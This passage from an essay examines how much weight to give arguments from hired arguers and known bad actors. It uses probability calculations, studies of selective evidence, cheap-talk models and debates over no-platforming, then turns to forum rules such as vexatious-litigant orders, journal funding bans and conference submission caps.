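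Others think a convincing argument always carries some weight. The debate often focuses on a parable about two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The boxes have signs, such as a blue stamp, that are slightly more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer works for whichever owner bids more, writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, and then fills the page with signs that favour box B. Because the arguer would have written the same conclusion wherever the diamond was, a buyer can learn from the conclusion only which owner paid.

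Critics reply that the arguer still has to support the conclusion, and some conclusions are harder to support than others. If a prosecutor who is determined to convict Bob of murder produces ten witnesses and several security recordings, that is strong evidence once somebody has checked it. But if the prosecutor's best evidence is a fight Bob had at school, Bob is probably innocent.

The two sides are talking about different things, the arguer's choice of conclusion and the quality of the case. The choice carries no information, but the quality usually does. The arguer has nothing to add for a buyer who has already weighed every sign on both boxes. Buyers with limited time will rarely have done that, so even a hired arguer may point out something they missed. The parable was also meant as a warning about one's own thinking, and people can use "my opponent is a clever arguer" to justify a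 conclusion they have already chosen.

### The best of a hundred attempts

How much a convincing argument is worth depends on how many times the arguer tried. Suppose Ana's company wants to show that the bridge is safe. Each attempt produces an argument that the chair finds convincing with a probability of 0.30 if the bridge is safe and 0.05 if it isn't. The company makes n attempts and shows the chair only the best one. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 minus the probability that they all fail, so the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is:

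LR(n) = (1 − 0.70ⁿ) / (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

If the company has nothing convincing to show, the ratio is (0.70/0.95)ⁿ, which favours the claim that the bridge is unsafe. The table gives both ratios and how confident a chair who started at 50 percent should be that the bridge is safe.

| Attempts | Convincing argument favours "safe" by | Chair's confidence afterwards | No convincing argument favours "unsafe" by | Chair's confidence afterwards |
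|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 1 | 86% | 1.4 to 1 | 42% |
| 10 | 2.4 to 1 | 71% | 21 to 1 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 1.006 to 1 | 50% | 18 trillion to 1 | almost 0% |

With ten attempts, a company with an unsafe bridge finds a convincing argument 40 percent of the time, so success is much weaker evidence of safety than it is with one attempt. But a company with a safe bridge fails only 3 percent of the time, so failure is strong evidence that the bridge is unsafe. With 100 attempts, the company will almost certainly find a convincing argument whether or not the bridge is safe, so the chair can ignore the argument without knowing what is wrong with it. The critics of the parable are right that the argument is still some evidence of safety, but the company is only 1.006 times as likely to find one if the bridge is safe, which is too small a difference to justify a morning's reading.

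Up to a point, wealth can make an arguer more informative. Suppose a chair begins at even odds and believes the company whenever it produces a convincing argument. The chair will be wrong 37.5 percent of the time if the company makes one attempt, 19 percent if it makes six, 21 percent if it makes ten and almost half the time if it makes 100. The error rate falls at first because a company that can afford only one attempt often fails to prove a true claim.

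These results depend on the chair knowing n, the number of attempts. If the company is equally likely to have made one attempt or 100, a convincing argument favours "safe" by only about 1.2 to 1, because most successes come from companies that tried 100 times. Failing to produce a convincing argument counts against "safe" by only 1.4 to 1, the same as if the company were known to have tried once. A rich arguer therefore benefits from hiding its budget when it fails, because the chair will attribute the failure to a lack of resources, and from appearing poor when it succeeds.

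A chair who does know n can ask for more than one argument. After ten attempts, a company with a safe bridge should have about three convincing arguments, and one with an unsafe bridge should usually have none or one. If the company can produce at least three, that favours "safe" by about 54 to 1. After 100 attempts, being able to produce at least three is almost no evidence of safety, because even a company with an unsafe bridge should have about five, compared with about 30 for a safe one.

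These numbers rest on the assumption that the attempts are independent, given whether the bridge is safe. That is reasonable if each attempt is a new experiment with its own random error, like the tobacco industry's small studies, but much less so if the same three employees keep rewriting a case based on the same inspection.

Suppose instead that 60 percent of safe bridges have a convincing case that the company can find, and that each attempt then finds it half the time. The other 40 percent have no case it can find. For unsafe bridges, the figures are 10 and 90 percent. A single attempt still succeeds 30 percent of the time for safe bridges and 5 percent for unsafe ones. But now a convincing argument favours "safe" by 6 to 1 however many attempts the company makes. Failure after ten attempts favours "unsafe" by only about 2.2 to 1, and further attempts hardly change that. So nobody should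 believe the table's figure of 18 trillion to 1 about a real company. But if the arguer learns from each failure, later attempts may be more likely to succeed, and convincing arguments for false claims could accumulate faster than in the table.

The calculation also treats every argument as either convincing or not. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that a judge who can see how good the best argument is may do better. In its simplest model, each observation is the truth plus random noise, and the judge sees either one random observation or the highest of k. A judge who knows k can correct for the highest being too high. The judge's accuracy then depends on how much the highest observation varies by chance.

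If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest of ten observations varies only about 59 percent as much as a single one, so the judge is better off with the selected observation. As the number of observations grows without limit, the judge learns the exact truth. If the noise is exponential, extreme values are more common, and the highest of ten varies about 24 percent more than a single observation, so the judge is worse off. So if the chair can grade arguments finely enough, and flukes are rare enough, the right response to a rich arguer is to expect a better argument. If the chair can only tell whether an argument passes some fixed standard, everything a rich arguer submits will pass.

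### When weak evidence backfires

A judge who reasons like this should sometimes become less confident in a claim after hearing evidence for it. If a prosecutor with a large staff calls one witness with a circumstantial story, the jury may reasonably conclude that the prosecutor had no stronger evidence. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. The sceptical judge in Milgrom and Roberts's model reasons similarly about facts that a party withholds.

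Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested whether people do this with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge has to decide whether the sticks' average length is more or less than five inches. One contestant wins if the judge says more, and the other wins if the judge says less. Each contestant may show the judge one stick.

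Suppose the contestant who wants the judge to say "more" shows a six-inch stick. Because it is longer than five inches, the stick taken alone slightly favours "more". But if it is the longest of the five, the other four would have to add up to more than 19 inches out of a possible 24 for the average to exceed five. That is unlikely, so a judge who expects to see the longest stick should lean towards "less".

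The 723 participants first said which sticks they thought each contestant would show, and then acted as the judge. About two thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. After seeing a weak stick, these people gave an average rating of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence had backfired. The others gave an average rating of 50.1, which is close to neutral.

This fits the calculation well, though participants were not randomly assigned their expectations. Those who predicted that contestants would show the strongest stick may have been thinking harder about the game, which could explain both answers. A cleaner test would randomly assign participants to be told either that the contestant had picked the stick or that it had come up by chance. The game was also much easier than most real disputes. The judges knew that there were exactly five sticks, they knew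 what each contestant wanted, and nobody could show them a fake stick. With a speaker who has a record of deceit, they would also have had to consider whether the evidence was fake.

The same reasoning explains why faint praise can be damning. If a former employer writes James a reference and praises only his very good handwriting, that is damning because the employer should know about his other qualities, but the same praise isn't damning from somebody who has only seen his letters. Barnett and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's reactions depended on how much the source seemed to know. Similarly, offering only a single weak argument should count against a company with 50 researchers but not against a resident who had one evening to prepare.

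People seem to discount selected evidence less reliably when it is harder to see what the speaker held back. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment based on an earlier version of Di Tillio and colleagues' model. One participant played a researcher who could manipulate the choice of sample, and another played an evaluator who decided whether to approve the result. The researchers manipulated the samples much as the model predicted, but the evaluators departed significantly from its predictions, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate.

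## Should a known bad actor be disregarded?

The evaluators in that experiment knew nothing about the past conduct of the person trying to persuade them, but judges often know about such conduct. Suppose Ana's bus company has twice given the council forged inspection certificates, and now sends it 40 pages arguing that the bridge is safe. The company is a bad actor, meaning a party with an established record of arguing deceptively or abusively.

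The chair can react in four ways. Distrusting the company's testimony means no longer taking its word for claims such as that an engineer visited in March. Discounting its arguments means reading the 40 pages but giving them less weight than if somebody else had sent them. Disregarding the company means not reading the pages. Denying it a platform means keeping it off the agenda, so that the councillors and the public don't hear it either.

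A good reason for one of these may be a poor reason for another. Two forgeries are enough reason to stop believing the company's unsupported word, but they don't show that the calculations on page 12 are wrong or that the public shouldn't see them.

### What is an opponent's word worth?

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that when the sender of cheap talk knows more than the listener and wants a somewhat different outcome, the sender in equilibrium reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

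Suppose the bridge's capacity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 tonnes. The council wants to set the weight limit exactly at the capacity, while Ana, who knows the capacity, wants the limit 2 tonnes higher. The council can't believe an exact figure from her, because if it did, she would add 2 tonnes. But it can believe her if she says only whether the capacity is below or above 6 tonnes. The council would then set a limit of 3 tonnes or 13 tonnes, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the capacity is 5 tonnes, Ana wants a limit of 7, which is closer to 3 than to 13, so she truthfully says "below". If it is 8, she wants 10 and truthfully says "above". If she wanted the limit 5 tonnes above the capacity, no dividing line would keep her truthful, and the council could learn nothing from her.

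A judge also learns nothing useful from a complete opponent, whose every gain is the judge's loss. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that the judge then does exactly as well as with no messages at all. The judge can do at least that well by ignoring the messages, and the opponent can prevent the judge from doing better by sending them at random.

This is a sound reason to distrust a complete opponent's testimony, but few bad actors are complete opponents. Ana's company wants its bus to cross the bridge but doesn't want the bus to end up in the river. According to the lecture notes, the result can also fail when two parties rank every option in opposite orders, if their preferences differ in strength.

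Clumsy liars can be informative too. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide whether a blue or a green policy was better on an imaginary alien planet. On each round, five experts from a news station each endorsed one of the policies. Each expert was right 75 percent of the time at a helpful station and 25 percent of the time at a lying one. The lying station was therefore just as informative to people who knew to believe the opposite. If all five of its experts endorsed blue, the odds were 243 to 1 that green was better.

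People learned to tell the helpful, lying and purely random stations apart, though they initially assumed that stations were helpful. They had more trouble with a slanted station, whose experts endorsed blue 90 percent of the time when blue was better and 50 percent of the time when green was better. If three of those five experts endorse blue, there is an 81 percent chance that green is better, because blue would usually get more support if it were better. People struggled to learn this when Schulz and colleagues gave them only noisy feedback about which policy had been better. A determined deceiver would be even harder to learn about, because it could change its behaviour once people had worked it out.

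More importantly, the cheap-talk argument covers only claims nobody can verify. Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts such claims with verifiable disclosure, as in Milgrom and Roberts's model, where a speaker can withhold facts but can't lie. Even a hostile speaker can inform the judge this way. If the company sends a certificate, the chair can phone the engineer whose name is on it. If the engineer confirms signing it, the two earlier forgeries are no reason to doubt the signature.

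### What is it worth to read the 40 pages?

Checking takes time, and it can go wrong. The value of listening to an argument is roughly:

value of listening = pV − c − (1 − p)qL

Here p is the chance that the argument is sound, V is what the judge gains if it is sound, and c is the effort of checking it. q is the chance that an unsound argument fools the judge, and L is the loss if it does. The numbers in the table are invented, and L is always 100.

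| Case | p | V | c | q | Value of listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stranger | 0.30 | 100 | 5 | 0.1 | +18 |
| Known bad actor | 0.02 | 100 | 5 | 0.1 | −12.8 |
| Bad actor with a possibly vital point | 0.02 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.1 | +5.2 |
| Bad actor whose argument is easy to check | 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

With V and L both at 100, c at 5 and q at 0.1, listening is worthwhile if the argument has more than about a 14 percent chance of being sound. In the bad actor's case, the expected loss from being fooled is 9.8, compared with only 5 for checking. Someone who is hard to fool can therefore justify reading more from bad actors than someone who is easily fooled. If checking took no effort and the judge could never be fooled, the formula would reduce to pV, which is never negative, in line with Good's theorem.

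High stakes alone don't justify listening. If V and L are both 1,000, the value of listening to the bad actor falls to −83. The third case in the table comes out positive because a sound argument would do ten times as much good as a mistake would do harm. A warning can have a similar imbalance, so a known liar's warning may be worth listening to even when the same liar's reassurance is not. If the chair wrongly believes the company's report of a crack in the bridge, the bus takes a detour for a week, but if the chair wrongly believes the company's claim that the bridge is safe, people may die.

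V also depends on who else is talking. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that somebody more reliable would make the same point in time. Hearing it from the bad actor then adds only a tenth as much, so V falls from 1,000 to 100 and listening is again not worth the risk. Disregarding a bad actor is much safer in a town with several competent engineers than in one where the company employs the only engineer.

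De Pinedo and Villanueva argue in *Epistemic De-Platforming* that nobody is automatically entitled to have their assertions treated as possibilities that others must rule out before they can claim to know something. On this view, the chair doesn't automatically owe the company a hearing, whatever the formula gives. One objection is that a dishonest council could refuse to look at anything by claiming it already knows the answer. The formula is less open to this abuse, because the chair has to put a number on p and can compare it with how often the company's past arguments turned out to be sound.

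### Giving a bad actor an audience

Some bad actors want attention more than agreement. The philosopher Neil Levy says that creationists sought debates with well-known scientists just to be able to say the debates had happened. They gained from taking part even if they lost. Scott's advice to decline such debates rests partly on the same worry.

But this is a reason not to answer in public, not a reason to leave the 40 pages unread, since the chair can read them at home without giving anyone publicity. Banning somebody also attracts attention. Levy accepts that an excluded speaker can cite the exclusion as a sign that others fear the truth. He thinks that whether a debate or a ban gives a speaker more legitimacy is partly an empirical question, and that the answer may vary by issue.

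Levy's main argument in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019) is that an invitation to speak at a respected venue is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how far to trust someone's opinion rather than about the subject itself. If the speaker's view is false, the invitation misleads the audience. Another speaker can rebut what the guest says about the climate, for example, but that doesn't rebut the impression that the university considers the guest worth hearing. Only facts about the guest or the invitation can do that, such as the news that the guest is the dean's cousin or made a large donation.

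Suppose a university invites one in 10 competent bridge engineers to speak and one in 100 incompetent ones. An invitation then makes the odds that an engineer is competent 10 times higher. This effect depends on the venue being selective. Anybody can speak at Speakers' Corner in Hyde Park, so speaking there doesn't add to a speaker's credibility, and Levy thinks it may even reduce it. By the same reasoning, letting Ana speak at a public question time open to everybody gives her company almost no credibility, while asking her to give the keynote at the council's conference on bridge safety gives it a good deal.

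Levy's longer paper, *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (2019), describes this as a powerful consideration in favour of excluding some speakers. Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, reply that exclusion also gives people misleading evidence. If a university keeps out critics of its staff's shared views, outsiders have a reason to think that those views haven't faced serious criticism, and may come to distrust its research generally. They think that in controversial cases neither the reasons for exclusion nor the reasons against it clearly outweigh the other, and they don't conclude that universities should invite everybody.

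They also doubt that teachers can replace a real opponent by presenting the opposing view themselves. In one experiment they cite, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had 47 people discuss how much compensation an accident victim should receive. One member of each group secretly worked for the researchers and argued for a much higher sum. The others came up with more thoughts on both sides of the question when they thought this person was sincere than when they knew the person was an assigned devil's advocate, even though the arguments were identical. The study was small, but it suggests that a dissenter's sincerity does some good.

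A bad actor offers much less of this benefit. Peters and Nottelmann set aside speakers known to spread false views by manipulation, and say that excluding them is hardly controversial. They also question whether companies paid to manufacture doubt about smoking or climate change are sincere dissenters. So the two sides nearly agree about known manipulators, provided that the host has identified them correctly, and disagree mainly about sincere people whose views the host finds wrong or abhorrent.

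Xin (2026), in *not up for debate?*, argues that letting one person speak can keep others quiet, whether or not the speaker is sincere. If a speaker's remarks add to the stigma that some people face, those people may stay away from the discussion or find that nobody believes them, and the forum loses their arguments. A rule that admits everybody may therefore produce less varied arguments than one that keeps out a few abusive speakers. Xin also reports little direct evidence about the effects of no-platforming, so nobody can say with much confidence how large any of these harms are.

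Hosts have options between giving a known bad actor a keynote and banning them. Peters and Nottelmann suggest that a crank can easily hijack a lecture, but will find it harder to hijack a classroom discussion with an expert present. Levy makes a related point in a handbook chapter, *Refusing debate*, that a topic which should be open to debate in one forum needn't be equally open in every other.

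### Does it matter who made the argument?

The most familiar objection to disregarding people is that an argument is valid or invalid whoever makes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, put this in terms of probability in a 2007 essay called "Argument Screens Off Authority". People use a speaker's reputation to guess whether the argument is any good. Once they have examined the argument completely, they no longer need the guess:

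P(claim is true | argument, speaker) = P(claim is true | argument)

If the chair has added up all 1,024 receipts, Ana's record of forgery makes no difference to the total. Rejecting her sum because she is a forger would be an ad hominem fallacy.

The equation holds only for the parts the judge has fully checked. Yudkowsky adds that in practice nobody can ignore authority completely, because a better-informed speaker is more likely to have considered evidence the listener hasn't heard of. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, also thought that attacks on a speaker's character are sometimes legitimate. A lawyer who shows that a witness has lied before gives the jury good reason to doubt testimony they can't verify. Levy likewise allows attacks on a speaker's credentials, because whoever invited the speaker has vouched for those credentials.

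The same argument can deserve less trust when it comes from a bad actor, even after a careful reading. Suppose an argument has ten steps and a 20 percent chance of containing one faulty step. The chair has time to check only the first nine and finds nothing wrong. If an honest engineer wrote the argument, the fault was equally likely to be in any step, so the chance that step ten is faulty is now only about 2.4 percent. If a deceiver wrote it knowing the chair would skip step ten, any fault would be there, so checking the other nine leaves the chance at 20 percent.

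The chair can narrow this gap by picking the nine steps at random after the argument arrives. The deceiver then can't tell where to hide the fault, and both authors end up at 2.4 percent. Unpredictable checks can therefore partly replace discounting. But they don't address evidence that the company left out, and the company's record still counts against it there.

### Who ends up on the list?

So far the chair has known for certain who the bad actor is. In practice, somebody has to decide who the bad actors are, and most people argue in reasonably good faith. Suppose 2 percent of the people who write to the council are bad actors. The council adopts a filter that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

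If 20 of 1,000 people are bad actors, a filter that correctly classifies 95 percent of each group flags 19 bad actors and 49 of the 980 honest people. About 72 percent of the 68 people it flags are therefore honest.

Disregarding everybody on this list would be a mistake. Suppose, as before, that an honest person's argument has a 30 percent chance of being sound and a bad actor's has a 2 percent chance. An argument from somebody on the list then has about a 22 percent chance of being sound. The value of listening to it is +9.4, which is lower than the +18 for an ordinary stranger but still well above zero.

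Now suppose the council adds a second, independent filter that is just as accurate, and disregards only people whom both filters flag. Together the filters catch 18 of the 20 bad actors and wrongly flag two or three honest people. The honest share of the list falls to about 12 percent, and the value of listening drops to about −9. This is a good reason to require an established record of several separate incidents before calling somebody a bad actor.

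The calculation assumes that the two filters make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both are people with the same politics. Peters and Nottelmann cite a meta-analysis of 51 studies, with over 18,000 participants, in which people on the left and right both rated information more favourably when it supported their politics. Skill at reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In another study they cite, people who were good at mathematics were 45 percent more likely to solve a problem correctly when the answer suited their political beliefs. A panel may therefore judge a speaker less reliably the more that speaker offends its members.

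Nathan Ballantyne points out in *Debunking Biased Thinkers* that when people disagree with someone, they often dismiss what that person says by attributing a bias to them. One of his examples is a person who gives no weight to some climate researchers' reports because of oil industry money. Such money is a real reason for suspicion. But someone who looks for bias only in people who disagree with them will find plenty of it, and everyone they label as biased will be an opponent.

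People can also get someone onto the list deliberately. If the council flags anybody who receives ten complaints, Ben's residents' group can get the company flagged by asking ten members to write in, even if the company said nothing false. Complaints are usually much easier to make than to investigate, so a large group has the same kind of advantage as somebody who floods a debate with weak claims. A dishonest side could use a rule against bad actors to silence an honest opponent with fewer supporters.

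### When distrust spreads

A group that distrusts outsiders may become unable to find out that it is wrong. In *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, whose members haven't heard the other side, from echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust everyone outside. Exposing people to the missing evidence can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. If the leaders have warned members that outsiders will call the group's claims lies, members will take an outsider's criticism as a sign that the leaders were right.

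Disregarding two-time forgers is very different from this. The chair distrusts one company because of something it did, and would still listen to other people who say the bridge is safe. The danger is that the chair starts to ignore every engineer who agrees with the company, on the assumption that only a bad actor would say the bridge is safe. Expert evidence could then no longer change the chair's mind.

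Distrust helps a community in one mathematical model and harms it in another. Holman and Bruner's *The problem of intransigently biased agents* adds a single agent that never gives up its bias to a simulated community of honest researchers who share their results. This one agent prevents the community from ever converging on the truth. One remedy the paper explores is to let the researchers choose whom to trust as they go along.

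O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, describe a community without any bad actors. As in Weatherall and colleagues' model of propaganda, scientists compare an established treatment with a new one that is in fact better, but here nobody hides any data. The scientists all want to find the better treatment, but they put less trust in data from colleagues whose opinions are further from their own. O'Connor and Weatherall measure a scientist's confidence that a colleague's reported result, E, really happened as:

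confidence in E = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P(E))

Here d is the difference between the two scientists' opinions, m is how quickly trust falls as that difference grows, and P(E) is the probability the scientist gave the result before hearing the report. If m × d is 1 or more, the report doesn't change the scientist's opinion.

Suppose Ben is 30 percent sure that the new treatment is better, meaning that it works for 60 percent of patients rather than 40 percent. A colleague reports one success. If Ben trusted the report fully, he would move to 39 percent. But the colleague is 60 percent sure, so the gap between their beliefs, d, is 0.3. With m at 2, Ben has only 68 percent confidence in the report and moves to 34 percent. If the colleague had been at least 80 percent sure, Ben would have stayed at 30 percent. In a harsher version of the model, people suspect that a distant colleague's report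 is the opposite of the truth, and a success reported by somebody who is 90 percent sure moves Ben down to 28 percent.

This creates a feedback loop. In an example from O'Connor and Weatherall, two scientists start out 60 and 30 percent confident in a new treatment. The first finds evidence for it and rises to 88 percent. The second is suspicious of that evidence and rises only to 45. The gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so the second scientist trusts the first even less than before. After enough rounds, the sceptics may stop listening to the only people still testing the new treatment.

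O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with communities of between two and 20 scientists. When scientists ignored colleagues they didn't trust, half of the runs ended with the community permanently split, 40 percent with agreement on the truth and 10 percent with agreement on the false view. Without any mistrust, every run ended in agreement, usually on the truth. The percentages depend on the settings, and O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking them too seriously. In general, more mistrust left more scientists believing in the worse treatment. Milder mistrust, which never cut anybody off completely, avoided permanent splits, but the community took two or three times as long to agree. This favours discounting people over disregarding them when the only complaint against them is that they disagree.

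A community that distrusts liars will do better than one that trusts everybody, but it will do worse if it treats disagreement as a sign of lying. Its members can find it hard to tell which they are doing. O'Connor and Weatherall use the dispute over Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, as their example. Some doctors believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and treat it with long courses. Most doctors think the lasting symptoms have other causes, and they point to trials in which long courses didn't help. Many on the majority side regard the others as quacks, and many on the other side think industry money has corrupted the majority. By the 1990s, Allen Steere, the doctor who first identified the disease in the 1970s, was receiving death threats from patients.

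Each camp could cite Holman and Bruner's model as a reason to ignore the other. They need a test of a source's honesty that doesn't depend on who is right about Lyme disease, such as whether the published trial matches the plan the researchers registered beforehand. The forged certificates are independent evidence of dishonesty in the same way, because even a chair who believed the bridge was safe would have to admit that they were forged.

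### Bounded distrust

In *Bounded Distrust*, Scott Alexander suggests a way to learn from a source you don't generally trust. He imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News, a conservative American television channel, watching its live report from a mass shooting at a baseball stadium. The liberal should believe the report. The channel may slant its coverage heavily, but inventing a shooting and faking the footage would cause an enormous scandal, and it has never done anything like that.

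His example from the other side is a *Washington Post* article suggesting that Abraham Lincoln was friendly with Karl Marx. It mentioned that Marx wrote to Lincoln, but left out that presidents get thousands of letters and that there is no evidence Lincoln read this one. Apart from the headline, most of its statements were literally true. Every major institution closely examined whether the 2020 election was rigged, so a conservative can dismiss the Lincoln article and still believe the *Post* when it reports that nobody rigged the election.

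In the listening formula, bounded distrust means estimating p separately for each kind of claim. Ana's company may exaggerate how safe its buses are, but it would be foolish to lie about how many it runs, since anyone can count them from the road. Kartik describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum, and most real claims are somewhere between them, because some lies are easier to expose than others.

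The method works less well on the worst offenders. Alexander's sources mislead people but stay within certain limits, so a listener can rely on them for some things. Forging a certificate is roughly equivalent to faking the footage, and once the company has done that, the chair knows much less about its limits. The chair can then safely rely only on claims that somebody can check, and may as well check them.

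Alexander admits that working out a source's limits is difficult and calls relying on that skill playing with fire. For people who lack it, he thinks distrusting everything may be safer than believing everything. Schulz and colleagues' experiment supports this caution, since people struggled to learn about slant when the feedback was noisy, and few people ever get clear feedback on whether a news story was fair.

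Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, accepts the basic idea but thinks Alexander has put the limits in the wrong place. In early 2022, he argued that the media had recently broken limits they used to respect, so a listener relying on the old limits would believe too much. He would be almost certain of the shooting in Alexander's example, partly because the report goes against the channel's interests. If a channel with a motive to exaggerate shootings reported one without live footage, he would put the chance that it happened at about 95 percent.

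He also points out that a source may break its own rules once, when enough is at stake to justify the damage to its reputation. A company could file accurate reports for ten years and then lie about the one bridge that matters to it. Its record would come almost entirely from cases where it had little reason to lie, so a chair who relied on that record would estimate p too high in the most important case.

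In *Conflict Theory of Bounded Distrust*, Zack Davis objects that Alexander treats trust too much as a matter of skill. In Davis's example, a driver stopped for speeding asks the police officer whether there is "some way we could take care of the ticket here". A corrupt officer and an honest one may both recognise the bribe offer, but they respond differently because they want different things. The driver chose vague words so that an honest officer couldn't prove anything in court. Likewise, when a government denies raising taxes but announces "revenue enhancements", its supporters may be relaxed about the phrase because they are on the government's side, not because they decode it better.

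Several readers replied that Alexander never assumed such sources were honest, and that the honest officer shows that people can understand a misleading message without going along with it. Both replies seem right, but Davis's objection still matters to anyone who has to rely on another person's judgment. If the chair says the company wouldn't lie about this particular bridge, residents can't tell whether the chair is a good judge of the company or a friend of its owner, though they can phone the engineer themselves.

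## Which rules protect a forum from being overwhelmed?

Residents can phone the engineer about one certificate. If Ana's company sends 300, nobody has time to call about them all, and a forgery may get through among the genuine ones. The council could restrict the company, or it could adopt a rule for everybody, such as a page limit or a deposit. Restricting particular people only works if the council can tell who they are and what they have done. General rules avoid that problem, but they also burden honest people.

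### Restricting particular people

In England and Wales, the Senior Courts Act 1981 lets the High Court make an order restricting anyone who has "habitually and persistently and without any reasonable ground" brought vexatious cases. Only the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, can apply for the order, which lasts indefinitely unless the court sets an end date. To sue, the person must then get permission from a judge, who will grant it only if the case has reasonable grounds and doesn't abuse the court's process. The person can't appeal a refusal. Judges can also make lighter, temporary orders without an application from the Attorney General.

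Under California's main test, a judge can declare people vexatious litigants if, within seven years, they have lost at least five cases they brought without a lawyer, not counting small claims. They then need permission to bring new cases without a lawyer, and the judge may require a deposit to cover the other side's costs. To get the order lifted, they have to show that the facts have materially changed and that lifting it would serve justice. If the judge refuses, they must wait a year before asking again.

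These orders are much milder than ignoring someone. A judge still looks at each new case, but can do so briefly and before the other side has to spend anything. The orders are also harder to abuse than the council's list of people with ten complaints, because California counts lost cases instead of accusations. But they burden people who can't afford lawyers, while a company that brings five hopeless lawsuits through a law firm doesn't meet California's count, even if it costs its opponents far more.

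Medical journals have used a test that takes even less work, because an editor can apply it without reading the paper. In October 2013, the *BMJ* and three of its sister journals announced that they would no longer consider research that the tobacco industry had funded, even in part. The editors argued that the industry had used research to create doubt and that journals had unwittingly helped it. Peer review can't easily prevent this, because reviewers see the study a company submits and not the ones it withholds.

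In Barnes and Bero's survey, 29 of the 31 reviews by authors with industry ties concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Readers learn very little from a group of authors who nearly always reach the same conclusion, so a journal loses little by rejecting their work.

Richard Smith, an earlier editor of the *BMJ*, took the opposite view. He defended the journal's decision in 2003 to publish a study of passive smoking partly funded by the tobacco industry, and thought that suppressing such work would be unscientific. A ban also excludes sound research that tobacco companies fund, for example on e-cigarettes. Because it relies on authors to declare their funding, it affects those who disclose it more than those who hide it.

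arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, punishes conduct instead of funding. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that authors now face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they posted AI-generated text without checking it. Invented references count, and so do leftover chatbot remarks such as an offer to make further changes, an example given by Maruccia. A moderator has to flag the paper and a section chair has to confirm the evidence, and the author can appeal. After the ban, arXiv accepts a paper from that author only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has.

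This is a good test for avoiding false accusations, since few careful authors cite papers that don't exist. But a careless author can pass it by deleting the chatbot's remarks and checking that the references are real, without reading the rest.

Bans also fail if people can come back under another name. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer program curl, tried banning people who sent him worthless AI-generated reports of security flaws, but LWN notes that they could open a new account the next day. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party pretends to be many.

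### The same limit for everyone

Equal speaking time is the most familiar general rule. It ensures that the meeting ends, but it didn't stop Ana from flooding the council with 20 claims. Page limits likewise protect the judge more than the weaker side, since a rich party can spend £1,000 on every page. They are hardest on a party whose true claim needs a long proof, such as 400 pages of load calculations. Treating unanswered claims as unproven removes much of the reward for flooding, but it disadvantages the party that has to prove something.

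A forum with hundreds of contributors can also limit how many items each may send. For its 2027 meeting, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets each author appear on at most five submissions. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors must also give their names, agree to have the paper made public, and send a video explaining the work. The STOC call for papers says the video should last 20 to 30 minutes.

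STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. Its public list shows 1,665. If three of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member would have about 50 papers to read, compared with 24 if there were 800 submissions.

We can't tell how many papers STOC would have received without the cap. But a cap of five only limits people who would have sent six or more, so it wouldn't reduce the load from a thousand new authors who send one each.

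Data from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, suggest that this is a serious limitation. For 2027, ICLR limited authors to 20 papers each, although fewer than 0.2 percent had exceeded that the year before. It also limited each author to one paper that had no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20 percent of the previous year's submissions had no qualified author, and about 40 percent of those came from people who had sent several, so the one-paper limit would have removed less than 8 percent of all submissions. According to STOC, submissions to ICLR rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in 2027, the year both limits applied.

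The caps also affect people who aren't flooding the conference. If a professor is already on five STOC papers, a sixth student can't submit joint work with that professor. ICLR set its limit as high as 20 partly because junior researchers don't control how many papers their supervisors join. It also acknowledges that its one-paper rule gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or trade "gift authorships" on work they didn't do. Papers without a qualified author were accepted at about half the usual rate, but many were excellent.

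STOC's video rule works differently, because it adds work to every submission. Somebody with five papers has to record about two hours of explanation. The committee doesn't plan to watch all 1,665 videos, which would take roughly 700 hours, or seven per member. Members may watch one when they suspect that the authors don't understand their own paper.

A good video shows that the author understands the result, but the result may still be wrong. An author who can't explain an AI's proof may also have submitted a valid one. This matters less to STOC than it would to a court, because STOC also wants talks whose speakers can answer questions.

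Requiring authors to give their names deters poor submissions by putting reputations at risk, though it deters well-known researchers more than unknown authors. It also lets reviewers favour famous authors. ICLR avoids this by hiding names during review, and keeps most of the deterrent by publishing them afterwards, even for rejected papers.

### Fees, deposits and random checks

A council that can't tell who is behind each submission can charge for submissions instead. A fee is the same for true and false claims. A deposit targets false claims better, because the council returns it if the claim holds up.

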